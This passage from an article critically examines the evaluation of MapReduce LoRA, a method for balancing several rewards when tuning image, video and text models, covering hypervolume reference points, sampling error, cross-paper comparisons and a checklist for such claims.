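| HunyuanVideo, motion quality | 90.0% | 121% | 97% |

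On video, the percentages make the motion gain look almost twice as large as the visual gain. The visual gain is larger when both are measured against the first-round experts, but the motion gain is larger when they are measured against the best experts, and neither gain exceeds what an expert achieved. Measuring against experts therefore has its own weakness, because an undertrained expert makes any rival look good. It is still more informative than a percentage, because adding a constant to a score or changing its units doesn't affect the result.

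Another problem with averaging several scores into one number is that the result can depend on which models and scores are included. Zhao and colleagues standardise eight scores across all the models in their table and average them for each model. Their method, MARBLE, gets 1.12, and DiffusionNFT, trained on one reward after another, gets 1.02. Removing the weakest model, an untuned generator with one sampling setting switched off, cuts MARBLE's lead from 0.10 to 0.05. If the average included only the five training rewards, DiffusionNFT would come first.

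### The reference point of a hypervolume

The HunyuanVideo results show how strongly the reference point can affect a hypervolume. The untuned model scored 3.25 for visual quality and 0.95 for motion. Each front consists of eleven mixtures of two experts, and the first-round front is the one Rewarded Soups produces.

| Front | Measured from the untuned model | Measured from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Video, first round | 0.67 | 7.1 |
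| Video, third round | 1.56 | 9.2 |
| Increase | 135% | 30% |

The same scores thus support a claim that the front more than doubled and a claim that it grew by less than a third. When every model on a front beats the untuned one on both rewards, the two measurements have a simple relationship:

area from zero = area from the untuned model + 3.25 · M + 0.95 · (V − 3.25),

where M is the best motion score on the front and V the best visual score. For the first round, this gives 0.67 + 5.40 + 1.06 = 7.13. The last two terms make up 91 per cent of the total and depend only on the two ends of the front. A distant reference point therefore mostly rewards the best single scores, while a close one gives more weight to the compromises in between.

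A ranking can reverse depending on which part of the front is compared. On Stable Diffusion, repeated merging improved the middle of the front for GenEval and PickScore, but both ends got slightly worse between the first and third rounds.

| Front for GenEval and PickScore | Measured from the untuned model | Measured from zero |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.258 | 21.59 |
| Third round | 0.316 | 21.35 |

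Repeated merging enlarged the front by 22 per cent when the front was measured from the untuned model's scores, but shrank it when measured from zero. Most of that loss comes from a drop of 0.01 in the highest GenEval score, because measuring from zero multiplies the drop by a PickScore of about 22. Zero is a poor reference point here because no tuned model has a PickScore anywhere near it, but a reader who sees only the final number can't tell that a small drop was magnified in this way.

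Tan and colleagues use the worst tested score as the reference point, which avoids an arbitrary zero. But adding one very bad method to the comparison can then move the reference point and change every method's hypervolume. It is safer to fix the reference point before the experiment, publish it, and check whether a second reference point gives the same ranking. The MapReduce LoRA researchers published the individual scores, which lets readers check this themselves.

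### Sampling error and differences between runs

A benchmark tests a sample of prompts, so a small lead may be luck. If a model passes a share p of n independent tests, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With GenEval's 553 prompts and p at 0.9, the standard error is 0.013. The standard error of the difference between two such models' scores is √2 times as large, or 0.018.

Official GenEval accuracy is the average over six task categories, as *DualHeads* (2026) notes. Averaging the published category scores for Stable Diffusion gives 0.913 for the joint run and 0.897 for repeated merging, so the gap before rounding is nearer to 0.017. If the 553 prompts are divided about evenly among the categories and each gets one picture, the standard error of this gap is also 0.017. The evaluation in *DiffusionRVGE* (2026) uses four pictures per prompt, which would reduce the error to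 about 0.009 if the four results were independent. But a model tends to fail on all four pictures when the prompt is hard, so the true error would be between 0.009 and 0.017. Joint training may really be better on GenEval, but these scores aren't enough to show it.

On FLUX, the category scores average 0.887 for repeated merging and 0.885 for the closer joint run, so the lead is 0.002 rather than the apparent 0.01.

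OCR scores are harder to analyse because a picture can earn partial credit. *DualHeads* describes a version that gives a picture full marks if it contains the requested text and otherwise deducts marks in proportion to the number of wrong letters. Scores with partial credit vary no more than pass-or-fail scores with the same average, so the formula above gives an upper limit. With the 1,018 cases that *MapReduce LoRA* used, the standard error of a difference is at most 0.009 on FLUX and 0.011 on Stable Diffusion. The merged model's OCR lead of 0.005 on FLUX is within the noise, while the joint run's lead of 0.019 on Stable Diffusion is probably real. Repeated measurements of one model can also differ. The Stable Diffusion expert for GenEval has an OCR score of 0.654 in the main paper and 0.658 in the supplement.

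The PickScore leads are much more secure. Repeated merging beats the joint runs by 0.49 on Stable Diffusion and 0.84 on FLUX. If scores have a standard deviation of one point across pictures, an average over 2,048 pictures has a standard error of about 0.02. The dominance on FLUX therefore consists of a clear win on PickScore and ties on the other two measures.

Ties matter because chance alone can make one model appear to dominate another. If two models are equally good on three scores and luck decides each comparison separately, one will appear to dominate the other a quarter of the time. This risk falls as the number of scores grows, but it rises when a paper compares its method with many rivals.

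None of these calculations covers differences between training runs. Testing a model on more prompts shows how good that copy is, but not whether training again from another random start would produce an equally good model. The MapReduce LoRA tables include no measure of variation between runs. For the video test, the researchers used the same four random seeds for every model, which makes the comparison of finished models fairer but doesn't show how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

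Other experiments suggest how large this variation can be. Zhao and colleagues report a PickScore for their full method of 22.83 in one table and 22.62 in another. If both scores come from equivalent runs, variation between runs can change the score by 0.21, almost as much as the 0.28 lead of repeated merging over Rewarded Soups on Stable Diffusion. Repeated merging has larger leads over joint training. Lee and colleagues trained each method with five seeds, so readers can compare a lead with the variation directly.

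### Scores from different papers

It is tempting to combine several papers' tables into one ranking. Zhao and colleagues also tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and MARBLE's scores of 0.94 on GenEval, 22.83 on PickScore and 0.96 on OCR are all higher than those of repeated merging. But the untuned generator also scores differently in the two papers:

| Test of the untuned generator | GenEval | PickScore | OCR |
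|---|---|---|---|
| In *MapReduce LoRA* | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.60 |
| In the MARBLE paper, with guidance | 0.63 | 22.34 | 0.59 |
| In the MARBLE paper, without guidance | 0.24 | 20.51 | 0.12 |

An untuned generator scores much worse without guidance, the setting that strengthens the prompt's influence, so the size of a reported gain depends on which baseline the developers choose. A tuned generator that scores 0.94 on GenEval has improved by 49 per cent over the untuned generator with guidance, but by 292 per cent over the same generator without it.

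The prompts differ too. MapReduce LoRA's PickScores come from 2,048 cases. Zhao and colleagues used DiffusionNFT's evaluation code. *DiffusionRVGE*, which follows the same protocol, describes a PickScore test with five pictures for each of 200 DrawBench prompts. Averages over different sets of prompts can't be compared directly.

Comparing each model's gain over its own starting score removes some of this difference. MARBLE gained 0.31 on GenEval, 0.49 on PickScore and 0.37 on OCR, while repeated merging gained 0.22, 0.77 and 0.32, so neither leads on all three. The sequentially trained DiffusionNFT model gained 0.31, 1.46 and 0.32, which matches or exceeds repeated merging on GenEval and OCR and is nearly twice its gain on PickScore. This doesn't show that DiffusionNFT is better, because the prompts and rewards differ, but it makes DiffusionNFT the most important missing comparison. DiffusionNFT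 appeared in September 2025, two months before MapReduce LoRA, so its absence from the first version of the MapReduce LoRA paper is understandable.

MapReduce LoRA reports a gain of 31.88 per cent on GenEval, against 4.41 per cent for CaPO. One problem with this comparison is that CaPO used a different generator. Another is that only MapReduce LoRA's model was trained on GenEval, so a large difference was to be expected.

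A direct comparison would test the claim better than any of these adjustments. Three methods from 2026 could have been compared with MapReduce LoRA on a model they share with it. ParetoSlider, from Golan and colleagues, and MARBLE tune the same Stable Diffusion model as MapReduce LoRA, and MAESTRO, from Lee and colleagues, tunes the same Llama 2 model. None of their main comparisons includes MapReduce LoRA, so they neither support nor refute its claim.

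Claims to be first need the same care. Zhao and colleagues call MARBLE the first method for balancing several rewards when tuning diffusion models by reinforcement learning. But a month earlier, Golan and colleagues had described Parrot (2024) and Flow-Multi as balancing rewards in text-to-image models. MARBLE's way of combining gradients may still be new in this setting, but that would be a narrower claim.

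### What "across modalities" covers

The word "modalities" suggests breadth, so it helps to list what the researchers tested in each one.

| | Images | Video | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev | HunyuanVideo | Llama-2 7B |
| Training rewards | Objects, human preference, rendered text | Visual quality, motion quality | Helpful and harmless; faithful and preferred |
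| Rivals on the same base model | Experts, Rewarded Soups, two joint runs | Experts, Rewarded Soups | Rewarded Soups, Bone Soups |
| Source of rivals' results | Own runs | Own runs | Plots in the Bone Soups paper |
| Scorers kept out of training | Three | None | None |

The evidence is strongest for images, weaker for video and weakest for text. The image experiments use two base models, a joint-training baseline and unseen scorers. The video experiments use one base model and two rewards from the same scoring system, VideoAlign, so a fault in that system could affect both. For text, the competing methods' curves come from an earlier paper, so small differences in the starting model or the scoring could shift one curve relative to another.

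The baselines in the text experiments also limit the claim. Bone Soups and Rewarded Soups both merge expert models, so the comparison shows only which merging method did best. It leaves out joint training, steerable models such as Panacea, and guided decoding methods such as PARM, all of which researchers had already tested on language models of similar size.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so results obtained with it are limited evidence about current chatbots. A newer model already tuned extensively for helpfulness and safety may have less to gain, and its remaining trade-offs may be different. Comparisons between methods on Llama 2 can still be fair, and Lee and colleagues still used it in October 2026, which helps readers relate new results to old ones.

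The claim is about a recipe applied to separate models for pictures, video and text. The training algorithm differs in each modality, but all the experiments repeat a cycle of training separate experts, averaging them and starting again. This cycle improved on a single merge in all three settings. That is good evidence that the improvement isn't a quirk of one generator, but it doesn't show that the cycle beats the best alternative in each setting.

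Lee and colleagues show how to state the limits of a claim. In their abstract, they claim the best front "on most tasks" and the lowest training cost "among the compared methods". A reader can check both claims against the paper's tables.

### A checklist and the narrowest claim

These questions apply to any method that claims to be the best at balancing several preferences:

1. Does it dominate the strongest rival, or only lead on some scores? Does the rival remain on the combined front?
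2. Did every method start from the same model, with the same amount of training and the same effort spent on tuning?
3. Are the gains relative to the best rival? Would they look different if a constant were added to the score?
4. Where is the hypervolume's reference point, and does the ranking survive another reasonable choice?
5. Is each lead larger than the sampling error and the variation between training runs?
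6. Did the rivals' scores come from the same prompts, sampling settings and scoring code?
7. Do people or unseen reward models agree with the training rewards?
8. Does each modality have its own strong rivals?

The narrowest claim that the data for MapReduce LoRA support is about merging. On two image generators and one video generator, repeatedly training experts and averaging them equally produced a model with higher training rewards than merging the first-round experts once. On Stable Diffusion, longer training explains only a small part of that lead. On the same image generators, repeated merging scored clearly higher than joint training on PickScore, about the same on GenEval, and the same or slightly lower on OCR. On Llama-2 7B, the plotted fronts for MapReduce LoRA lie outside those of two other merging methods.
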